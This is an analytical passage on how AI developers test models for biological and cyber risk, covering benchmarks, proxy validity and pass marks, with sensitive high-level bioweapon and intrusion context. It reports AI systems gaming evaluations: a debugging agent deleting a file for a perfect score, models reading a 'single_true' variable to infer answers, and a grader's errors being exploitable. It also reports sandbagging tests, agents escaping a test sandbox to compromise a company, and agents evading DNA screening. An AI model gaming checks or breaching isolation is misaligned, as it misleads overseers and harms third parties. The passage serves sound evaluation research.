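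The argument begins with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides it into one claim about familiar kinds of attack and another about new kinds. For familiar attacks, it lists scenarios and makes a claim about each. One of these claims is that the model cannot help a technical person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

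Nobody can test this on a real power station, so the template replaces it with a claim that the model stays below set scores on two collections of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to recover hidden text from a target system. One collection is about finding flaws and the other is about exploiting them. The developer can check this claim by running the tests. But the results support the claim about infrastructure only if the challenges are an adequate proxy, so the template adds a separate claim that they are.

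Goemans and colleagues split the separate claim into two parts. The tasks must be a strong indicator of what the model could do for this attacker in a realistic setting, and the pass marks must correspond to real differences between attackers. To support the second part, a developer would need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, although volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. The developer could also ask experts to estimate the scores, or check how well people can predict a model's results under new conditions.

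The template also lists ways the claim could fail. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on, though outside reviewers could help with this. Adding up the scores can hide what a model could do by combining several skills. The developer also has to claim that the tasks and the pass marks are the only things that need checking, and Goemans and colleagues leave this "as an assumption unsupported by evidence".

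If the challenges turn out to be a poor guide to attacks on infrastructure, the model's failure on all of them wouldn't support the claim that it can't carry out such attacks, and neither would its failure on more challenges of the same sort.

Goemans and colleagues make a similar assumption earlier in the template. They recommend testing the "easiest" scenarios, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with anything worse. This works well if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's uneven results are a reason for some caution, since a model can be weak at one part of an attack and much stronger at another.

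### Construct validity and task similarity

Psychologists and other social scientists have long dealt with the same problem under the name "construct validity", the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which tested models on capture-the-flag challenges, acknowledges that these challenges are only a proxy for broader cybersecurity ability.

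Gekker and colleagues give examples of tests that failed to measure the intended skill. Researchers have used challenges from a well-known student hacking competition to measure dangerous cyber skills, but some of those challenges are general computing puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze, which test a real ability that has little to do with attacks. In a debugging test, an AI system had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It earned a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and producing nothing, so the score didn't measure debugging.

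Fixing one such problem can create another. Suppose a tester wants to measure whether a model can discover new software flaws. The model may remember the test flaw from its training data or find a description of it online. The tester can turn off internet access, but that makes the task less realistic because real attackers have it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) separates these problems into internal validity (whether the score reflects the capability) and external validity (whether the capability carries over to real use).

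*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* contains the most detailed proposal for checking a proxy, a scale that measures how similar two tasks are. The scale would describe every task with 18 numbers, covering the reasoning, fields of knowledge and resources it needs, and features of the risk such as how easily others could detect the activity. A formula turns two such descriptions into a similarity score.

The proposal's passing standard, an R² above 0.25 on similar tasks, allows large errors. If uplift on the target tasks typically differs from the average by 20 points, a proxy with an R² of 0.25 reduces the typical error only to about 17 points. The standard in the proposal's appendix is even weaker. It is a correlation of 0.25, or an R² of about 0.06, which would leave the typical error at about 19 points.

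The appendix also gives an example. The proxy task is to design a way of making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is a plan for acquiring biological materials that could be misused. The similarity score is 0.78, which a second formula converts into an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid. The researchers say that they chose the values in this second formula for illustration, and nobody should rely on them. With those values, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68 per cent chance of being valid. In the similarity formula as printed, doubling all the weights also halves the score, so 0.78 means little without the weights, which the example doesn't list.

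The two tasks in the example have similar ratings for reasoning and knowledge but differ widely on all four features of risk. This is likely to be common, because a proxy has to be safe and so must lack some of what makes the target task harmful. The appendix also requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task, which they can't do when the target is a real attack. They could instead use safe tasks as targets and work gradually towards more realistic ones. If a proxy failed to predict performance even on the tasks most similar to it, that would be a good reason to drop it.

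### The dispute over biological threat models

Peppin and colleagues apply the same kind of criticism to biology, but they direct it at the threat models themselves. They reviewed one in which a language model helps someone find information and plan an attack, and another in which specialised AI tools trained on biological data help someone design a new biological agent.

For the first threat model, they found little evidence of uplift in the studies available in 2024. An early study reported that students with no scientific training got worrying help from chatbots, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant difference. For the second threat model, they argued that biological tools were still unreliable, lacked data and needed skilled users, which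 limited the danger mainly to states and other sophisticated groups.

Peppin and colleagues object more broadly that information is usually only an early stage of the chain, and they knew of no empirical study that connected better information to success at the later stages. They recommend analysing the whole chain instead of concentrating on a model's knowledge. They say they aren't dismissing the possibility that AI could increase the risk, and that "such dismissal would be irresponsible".

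The best reply is that nobody could publish or collect most of the missing evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key information about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and the results of safety assessments is confidential, and that testing is often prohibited. The public literature would therefore look thin whether the danger was large or small. The existing studies were also small. A study with 25 people in each group can easily miss a real effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers who want to claim safety instead test whether any effect falls within limits they set in advance.

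The evidence has changed since 2024. The same paper lists an Anthropic study in which people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons scored 2.5 times as high as people without it, a significant difference. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio was 1.7 and not significant. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the conclusion that the literature didn't support a significant increase in risk, and also a finding that recent models can give significant guidance to motivated actors. But writing a plan is part of the information stage, so these results don't address the objection about the rest of the chain.

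An example helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a novice who has the right information has a 0.1 per cent chance of completing all the laboratory stages. If 80 per cent of novices can already find and understand that information online, a perfect adviser raises the overall chance by only a quarter, from 0.08 to 0.1 per cent. If only 10 per cent can, the same adviser raises it tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, even though the laboratory work is no easier. Peppin and colleagues are right that the chance stays low in both cases, but a tenfold increase could still matter a great deal if a single success would kill thousands of people.

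Both a developer who relies on a knowledge benchmark and a critic who dismisses it need evidence on whether novices fail for lack of information. Pointing out that the later stages are hard is not enough. Both also need to check whether the model helps with the laboratory work itself, because if it does, the 0.1 per cent is no longer fixed.

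## Biology tests and their pass marks

Much of the published evidence on whether a model could give novices biological knowledge they lack comes from sets of questions. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg looked at the biological evaluations in developers' latest system cards. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The most common were the public benchmarks WMDP, LAB-Bench (which includes ProtocolQA) and the Virology Capabilities Test.

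### What the main tests contain

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry. Its makers wanted to help researchers develop ways of removing such knowledge from a model. It suits that purpose well, because a model that can no longer answer a question after the treatment has presumably lost some of that knowledge. Developers later reported WMDP scores as evidence about risk, which is much harder to measure. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions read like a science quiz, and someone who knows the facts in a textbook may still be unable to get an experiment to work.

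ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse designed to test whether AI systems could be useful assistants to biologists. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. This is closer to practical work than WMDP is, but Ho and Berg were unsure how well the artificial errors reflect real ones, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

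The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, is harder and more practical. Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote the questions. Each question describes a detailed laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture. In the version OpenAI uses, each of the 322 questions has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

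The strict scoring helps explain that low average. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time. If the judgements are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right only 0.78⁶, or about 22.5 per cent, of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 93 per cent of the time gets the whole question right about 65 per cent of the time. The model's score is nearly three times the virologist's, although the model is only 15 percentage points more accurate on individual statements.

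Ho and Berg considered the virology test substantially more informative about risk than the other two, because it focuses on tacit knowledge that matters for work with animal viruses. By June 2025, models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench but not the virology test. Models have since improved on it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 per cent on both the original test and a newer version that SecureBio designed to be more resistant to shortcuts. Shortcuts therefore probably explain little of the model's score. OpenAI now uses WMDP questions to check whether a model can deliberately underperform without a monitor noticing.

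OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench partly to avoid relying on published protocols. Scientists with PhDs in relevant fields wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing at least several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, each describing a result spoiled by a subtle or realistic mistake. The model has to answer in its own words, and it can't have found the procedures online. But Batalis's point about planted errors still applies, because the person who described each failure already knew its cause.

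These tests measure advice, but SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces ABC-Bench, in which AI agents carry out parts of the work themselves. The agents design DNA fragments, redesign them to evade DNA synthesis companies' screening, and write code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. Every model SecureBio tested did better than the median PhD biologist on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did the same on the robot task. The models did less well at evading screening, a task with no published procedure to follow.

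The comparison with biologists somewhat exaggerates the models' biological skill. All three tasks involve programming, and the biologists most consistently fell behind on the programming, even though they had at least two years of coding experience. SecureBio suggests that the screening task may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity, because it depends more on biological creativity and the biologists were most competitive on it.

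SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. An assistant gave the model photographs and passed on error messages, and the DNA assembly worked in all three attempts. This is good evidence that the score carries over to the same task in a laboratory, but not much evidence about the other steps. SecureBio describes ABC-Bench as covering "a narrow slice" of what a person would need to acquire and use a dangerous pathogen.

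Sceptics consider hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory the main obstacles, and a question set can test neither. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because expert discussions of synthetic virology treat it as one bottleneck among several. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, so even someone who thinks tacit knowledge is the bottleneck should treat a high score on a troubleshooting test as some evidence of capability.

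### OpenAI's four tests for High

OpenAI's High level is about novices who create known threats. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. All four of its automated tests for High therefore cover these skills.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Source of the mark | Astra's score | Astra's refusal-adjusted score |
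|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

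The refusal-adjusted scores count refusals as correct answers, so they are upper estimates of ability. With these scores, Astra exceeded three of the four pass marks, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat it as High. OpenAI added that further laboratory uplift studies might eventually change this conclusion.

Astra fell short of the experts' mark on ProtocolQA but easily exceeded the mark on TroubleshootingBench, although both tests are supposed to measure whether a model can find out what went wrong with a protocol. This is odd because ProtocolQA's procedures are well known and published, while Astra could not have read TroubleshootingBench's procedures online. Models had also largely saturated the multiple-choice LAB-Bench by 2025. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of the ProtocolQA questions, and more than a year later Astra was still about nine questions short of the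 mark. If a developer had used only one of the two tests, its choice of test would have determined whether it concluded that Astra was better or worse than a good expert at this task.

One possible explanation is that the errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, so several repairs may seem reasonable when the answer key accepts only one. But the best experts did better than Astra on the same questions. Another possible explanation is that the two groups of experts differed. It is hard to tell the cause from the scores alone, which is a good reason not to treat the tests as interchangeable measures of troubleshooting.

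The mark for the tacit-knowledge test, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, is a different kind of standard from the other three. OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and found that 80 per cent of these answers were right, so the mark is not the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's. If five experts each have a two-in-three chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 79 per cent of the time. A mark of 80 per cent could therefore come from experts who individually score about 67 per cent, and a model could score well above the typical expert without reaching it.

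OpenAI thinks that models may have saturated this test and may be close to saturating TroubleshootingBench, and is considering retiring both. A score of 63 per cent may still reflect saturation, because some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous. If OpenAI had already dropped the two tests, Astra would have been above one of the remaining marks and below the other, so the finding that it exceeded three marks out of four is less firm than it sounds. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed TroubleshootingBench at the end of October, along with ProtocolQA and the virology questions. It also listed a test called "Biorisk knowledge", but none with the tacit-knowledge test's name.

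OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still separates its biology tests into those for High and those for Critical. According to the blogger thezvi, who reviews developers' system cards, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical. OpenAI again classified the model as High in biology. GPT-6 Astra's refusal-adjusted scores on virology and TroubleshootingBench were 32 and 27 percentage points above the pass marks, so a slight fall would not have brought its successor below either. On SecureBio's own run of the virology test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Such small changes in opposite directions are weak evidence that the newer model knows either more or less virology.

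### What an expert's score has to do with a novice

Three of OpenAI's pass marks represent the score of an expert who outscores about four-fifths of a group of experts. The definition of High, however, is about what novices can do with help. The two are presumably connected because a novice using a model that reaches these marks can consult something like a very good expert.

This is a reasonable starting point, because a model that answers troubleshooting questions worse than almost every expert is unlikely to be an outstanding tutor, and developers can compare a model with experts far more cheaply than they can run a laboratory trial. But there is no particular reason for the danger to begin at the 80th percentile. The average virologist scored 22.1 per cent, and a novice who could consult an average virologist at any time would surely do better than one who couldn't. A model that scored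 27 per cent would beat that virologist but still fall below OpenAI's mark of 31 per cent.

The pass mark could also be too low, since a model might score far above the experts and still not help a novice who can't describe the problem or carry out the advice.

A pass mark about novices would have to take into account how many problems a project involves, how many suggestions the novice can try for each, and whether the novice can tell when one works. Suppose a novice must solve ten separate problems, and each of the model's suggestions has an independent 63 per cent chance of being right. With one try per problem, the novice would complete the project about 1 per cent of the time (0.63¹⁰). With three tries per problem and the ability to tell when one works, the novice would have about a 95 per cent chance of solving a given problem (1 − 0.37³) and a 59 per cent chance of solving all ten.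 Under the same conditions, a novice using a model that is right 31 per cent of the time would solve all ten less than 2 per cent of the time.

This example overstates how much retrying helps, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again. Still, the same accuracy could give a project almost no chance of success or a better than even one, depending on how many attempts the novice can make and whether they can recognise success. A pass mark set at the 80th percentile of a group of experts doesn't measure either factor.

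### How soft is a mark from twelve experts?

Even if the 80th percentile were the right standard, 12 experts are too few to estimate it precisely. If the 12 are a random sample from a large population of similar experts, each has an 80 per cent chance of scoring below the population's 80th percentile.

The chance that all 12 members of the sample score below the true 80th percentile is 0.8¹², or 6.9 per cent. In that case, the percentile is above the highest score. The chance that six or fewer score below it is 1.9 per cent, and in that case it is below the 7th-lowest score. The true 80th percentile therefore lies between the 7th-lowest score and the highest about 91 per cent of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident only that the pass mark belongs somewhere among the scores of the top half of the group.

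If the top six experts on TroubleshootingBench had scored 29, 31, 34, 37, 42 and 50 per cent, the range for the true 80th percentile would run from 29 to 50 per cent. These scores are invented, but a common percentile formula would give OpenAI's mark of 36.4 per cent. A model that scored 40 per cent would be above that mark, but nobody could say with much confidence that it was better than four-fifths of such experts. Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 63.46 per cent is above the whole range, so under these figures the small sample would not affect the finding.

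Larger groups of experts give a more precise estimate of the true 80th percentile, but precision improves slowly with group size. With the 19 experts behind the ProtocolQA mark, the range from the 13th-lowest score to the highest has about a 92 per cent chance of including the true value. With the 36 virologists, the range from the 25th-lowest score to the 33rd-lowest has about a 91 per cent chance. The uncertainty matters most for ProtocolQA, because Astra scored less than nine percentage points below the mark. If the 13th-lowest expert scored around 45 per cent, the sample would not clearly show whether Astra was above or below the true 80th percentile.

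These calculations also assume random sampling, and experts who agree to sit a long test are hardly a random sample. Some may work in a different speciality from the one in the question, or make little effort. SecureBio found that performance on ABC-Bench varied considerably between biologists, and thinks differences in motivation were probably part of the reason. A poorly motivated group produces a low mark, which makes a model look more dangerous by comparison. This errs on the side of caution, but it still underestimates what experts can do.

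### Pass marks in educational testing

Exam boards, which have had to justify pass marks for much longer than AI developers have, usually distinguish two kinds. A norm-referenced mark depends on how other people do, such as one that passes the top fifth of candidates, while a criterion-referenced mark depends on what a candidate needs to be able to do. Boards that license doctors or nurses generally prefer the second kind, because a nurse can outscore most of a weak class and still be unable to care for patients safely. OpenAI's 80th-percentile marks are norm-referenced, although its definition of High describes something that people can do.

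The best-known way to set a criterion-referenced pass mark is the Angoff method. A panel of judges imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The average of the estimates becomes the pass mark. If the estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the pass mark is 70 per cent.

A developer could similarly ask biologists to imagine the weakest adviser whose help would get a novice through the laboratory work, and to estimate how often that adviser would answer each question correctly. This would at least connect the pass mark to the definition of High. But while judges on a nursing panel have worked with nurses who were only just competent, no biologist has watched a barely adequate AI adviser help a novice make a weapon. The biologists' estimates would therefore be guesses, and even the average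 of many guesses can be wrong.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges use other evidence to sort people into competent and not yet competent, give both groups the test, and choose the score that best separates them. For AI, the groups would be models that have helped novices in laboratory trials and models that haven't. If the models that helped scored between 55 and 75 per cent on a troubleshooting test and the others scored between 20 and 40, a pass mark of about 48 would separate them, and it would be based on novices' actual results. The METR template proposes publishing a low score that would be reassuring and a high one that would be worrying, and setting these requires the same kind of evidence.

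Laboratory trials are slow, so a developer would have very few results from which to set the pass mark. But it would learn more about the score at which models begin to help novices from even one trial with a model whose score was known than from another dozen experts.

Boards also consider which mistake is worse. If passing an incompetent surgeon is worse than failing a competent one, the board can raise the mark to allow for measurement error. A developer that is more worried about missing a dangerous model than about flagging a safe one should lower its mark towards the bottom of the plausible range. With the invented scores above, it would use 29 per cent for TroubleshootingBench instead of 36.4.

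A pass mark's scale can be unclear. In a trial about planning to acquire bioweapons, Anthropic set Claude Opus 4's threshold at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg noticed that the internet-only group scored 25 per cent, which puts the threshold at 125 per cent. That threshold could be reached only if scores can exceed 100 per cent, and Anthropic did not specify their range.

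### The tests for Critical

At the Critical level, the model either helps an expert or works without any person involved. OpenAI hypothesises that the important bottlenecks at this level include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. Its tests cover only part of the second bottleneck. They measure how well a model predicts the outcomes of biological experiments, because good predictions would reduce a researcher's trial and error in the laboratory.

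OpenAI previously used three tests. It kept one, retired two and added three new ones.

| Test | What the score measures | Pass mark | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral-capsid packaging (kept) | Rank correlation between predicted and actual results | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function (new) | Share of variation predicted (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry (new) | Composite score for predicting and ranking results | 0.75 | 0.42 |
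| Virus–bacteria evolution (new) | Prediction error, so lower is better | 9.40 | 13.13 |
| Protein binding (retired) | Success at identifying the protein that binds | 30% | 0.0% |
| DNA sequence design (retired) | Wins against a freely available design program | 90% | 11.27% |

Dyno Therapeutics developed the capsid test, which concerns the protein shell, or capsid, of AAV, a small virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The model is given measurements for 5,000 variants of the shell and has to predict how well 1,100 others will package genetic material. Its score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. A simple baseline using ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288. OpenAI set the pass mark at 0.600 "preliminarily", on the advice of internal and external experts.

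Astra's score of 0.528 is almost the same as the 0.529 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,100 variants, chance would move such a correlation by only about 0.05 either way, provided the variants are reasonably independent. The measurement is therefore fairly precise, but the pass mark is not, because it depends on what experts think an expert attacker would find useful. If they had set the mark at 0.500, both models would have exceeded it.

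The three new tests use unpublished experimental data, so a model can't have seen the results in training. For SHP2, a well-studied human protein, the model gets measurements for about half of 411 small changes and predicts the effects of the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is more constrained than designing something new. It argues that a low score is therefore informative, because a model that can't do the constrained task probably can't do the open-ended one either. A high score would be much harder to interpret.

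The coronavirus test uses results from laboratory viruses that cannot reproduce, and the evolution test concerns viruses that infect bacteria, not people. As OpenAI says, both are further from a weapon than the abilities they stand in for. OpenAI considers them relevant because a model needs to combine different kinds of biological reasoning to do well. This claim about construct validity may be right, but it needs evidence that models that predict these results well are also better at the design work an expert would want help with.

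OpenAI calls setting a mark for each of the three new tests "difficult". It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also used a statistical baseline built from mutations that had recurred in other experimental lines. These marks were set in a way closer to the Angoff method than the marks for High were, because the experts judged what performance would be worrying. Their answers still don't measure danger, and OpenAI expects to change the marks as it learns more.

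Astra's distance from the pass mark varies a lot between tests. The evolution test uses negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigned a higher probability to the mutations that really appeared. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over the mutations, the gap of 3.73 between Astra's score and the mark means that Astra gave those mutations probabilities about 40 times too low to pass. A version of Astra that OpenAI trained not to refuse did slightly better on this test and the coronavirus test, but slightly worse on SHP2. None of its scores reached a mark, so refusals don't seem to explain why Astra fell short on the new tests.

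### Why OpenAI retired two of them

In the protein-binding test, the models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the models this. Picking one candidate at random would have been right 20 per cent of the time, but Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models often failed to settle on a single candidate, which has little to do with their knowledge of proteins.

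OpenAI's reading of the transcripts also showed that some interim versions of the model had worked out that only one candidate was correct. They inferred this from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true". A model that noticed the clue could score 20 per cent by guessing, without knowing any biology. Twenty independent experts had helped to choose the pass mark of 30 per cent, but their judgement couldn't have corrected for a leaked answer format.

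The DNA test had a different weakness because nobody checked the models' designs in a laboratory. Models had to design sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and a second AI system, BPNet, predicted how well each design would work. A model could therefore score well by learning BPNet's mistakes, and OpenAI expected this to become harder to distinguish from a real improvement in biology. All three new tests compare a model's predictions with laboratory measurements.

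A low score on the retired tests shouldn't reassure anyone about protein design in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-6.2 could have picked the successful candidates by itself. But an expert attacker could also use specialised models, and the definition of Critical covers an expert with whatever tools they have. A test of the language model alone may therefore miss what matters most, which is what an expert could do with both kinds of model.

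OpenAI has since tried tests that are closer to open-ended research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory ones. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. EUREKA-Bench tries to measure creative research more directly than the prediction tests do, by grading new computational methods separately for accuracy and novelty.

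The most ambitious of them, from Sequitur Research, gives the model several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. The model has to recover from mistakes and gets no help once it has started. This comes much closer to testing the part of the Critical definition about completing the whole process without human involvement, but it assumes a well-resourced, advanced facility, which many attackers wouldn't have. OpenAI has not yet set a pass mark for the test because it does not know what score would indicate a worrying amount of help to attackers.

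## Cyber tests and the step to attacks on defended systems

Cyber tests can come much closer to the real harm than biology tests. A tester can put a copy of a real browser on an isolated computer, let a model attack it, and report any flaws to the browser's maker. Nobody gets hurt as long as the isolation holds, though isolation failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking benchmark compromised another company's systems. But an isolated browser has no user to fool and no security team watching it, and breaking into one copy doesn't show whether a model could attack a thousand companies.

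### Six kinds of test

The main kinds of test are listed here roughly in order of how close they come to a real attack.

| Test | What the model has to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answer questions about attacks | Any action at all |
| Capture-the-flag exercises | Recover hidden text by exploiting a planted weakness | Choosing a target, combining many skills, defenders |
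| Known flaws | Find or trigger a flaw that people have already found in real software | Evidence that the model can find a new one |
| Exploit writing | Turn a flaw into control of a program | Often the discovery of the flaw, and always a victim |
| Cyber ranges | Carry out a long attack on a simulated network | Usually the first break-in, security staff and real users |
| Expert-led work on real software | Find and exploit new flaws in current products | Reaching a victim, staying hidden, attacking at scale |

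Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved from testing models with questions in a chat window to using exercises and then ranges. No model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time a year later. OpenAI's scores on its own exercises rose even faster, from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

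David Slater, co-founder of a company that uses AI to test clients' defences, said his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. In The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026), he argues that existing tests cover only the fundamentals and are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He has a business reason to think so, but AISI and OpenAI have also had to replace their easier tests.

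The last two rows of the table are realistic in different ways. Expert-led work uses the most realistic target but covers only a small part of an attack, while a range covers many more parts but on an imitation network. A model could do well at both and still fail against a real company whose security staff notice the attack on the first day.

### Why GPT-5.2 stayed below High

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it had not yet treated any model as High in cybersecurity. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that a High model would be able to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI had also reviewed past incidents in which such attacks did severe harm, and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from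 start to finish, and working consistently enough to do more damage or avoid notice.

OpenAI tested these skills with professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, CVE-Bench, and its own cyber range, which had nine scenarios. In CVE-Bench, a model must find and exploit known flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges and didn't show the model the applications' source code.

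The tests differ in how many attempts they allow, which matters for real attacks because each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker. On the exercises, a model gets credit if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, so a model that solves an exercise 10 per cent of the time gets credit for it about 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). On CVE-Bench, OpenAI counts a single attempt because it wants to measure consistency.

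OpenAI called GPT-5.2's performance on the exercises strong, but below the level of a potentially High model. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored 8 percentage points above GPT-5.1 Thinking and 11 below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It passed six of the nine range scenarios, and Codex-Max passed seven. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass.

OpenAI then listed weaknesses in its tests. The exercises have scripted solutions and test skills separately. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws are less broadly useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. The range has no defenders or monitoring that might disrupt an attack, and it has fewer distractions than a network people have used for years, so the best route is easier to find. For these reasons, OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

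GPT-5.2 fell short on the exercises and failed three range scenarios, so the "necessary" half of OpenAI's rule was enough to keep it below High. OpenAI would have had to rely on the "not sufficient" half only if the model had excelled on everything, so GPT-5.2 is not quite an example of a model with excellent scores that was still placed below High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* described a related model, released soon afterwards, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but also below High. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

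The claim that excellent scores on every test are necessary is also open to question. A model can meet the definition of High in two ways, so one that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in operating systems but poor at moving through networks could qualify and still fail the cyber range test. OpenAI adds that its results are probably lower bounds, since better tools or prompts could raise them substantially. A developer that requires excellent scores on every test before it considers a model High will sometimes miss a dangerous one.

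### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, which lead to the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. (AISI's first count for GPT-5.5, which appears in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, was 2 of 10.)

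Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which gave AISI other evidence that it was stronger.

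A small improvement at each step can also make a large difference to the result of a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising a model's chance of success at each step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would double how often it finished, from three times in ten to six. The steps in a real range vary in difficulty, so a model may repeatedly get stuck at one of them. In Cooling Tower, for example, the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI couldn't tell from the failure whether the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

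The score also depends on how much computing the tester uses. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven earlier models and found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a larger budget might get further than AISI did.

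Even so, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access to them. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI said it couldn't be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

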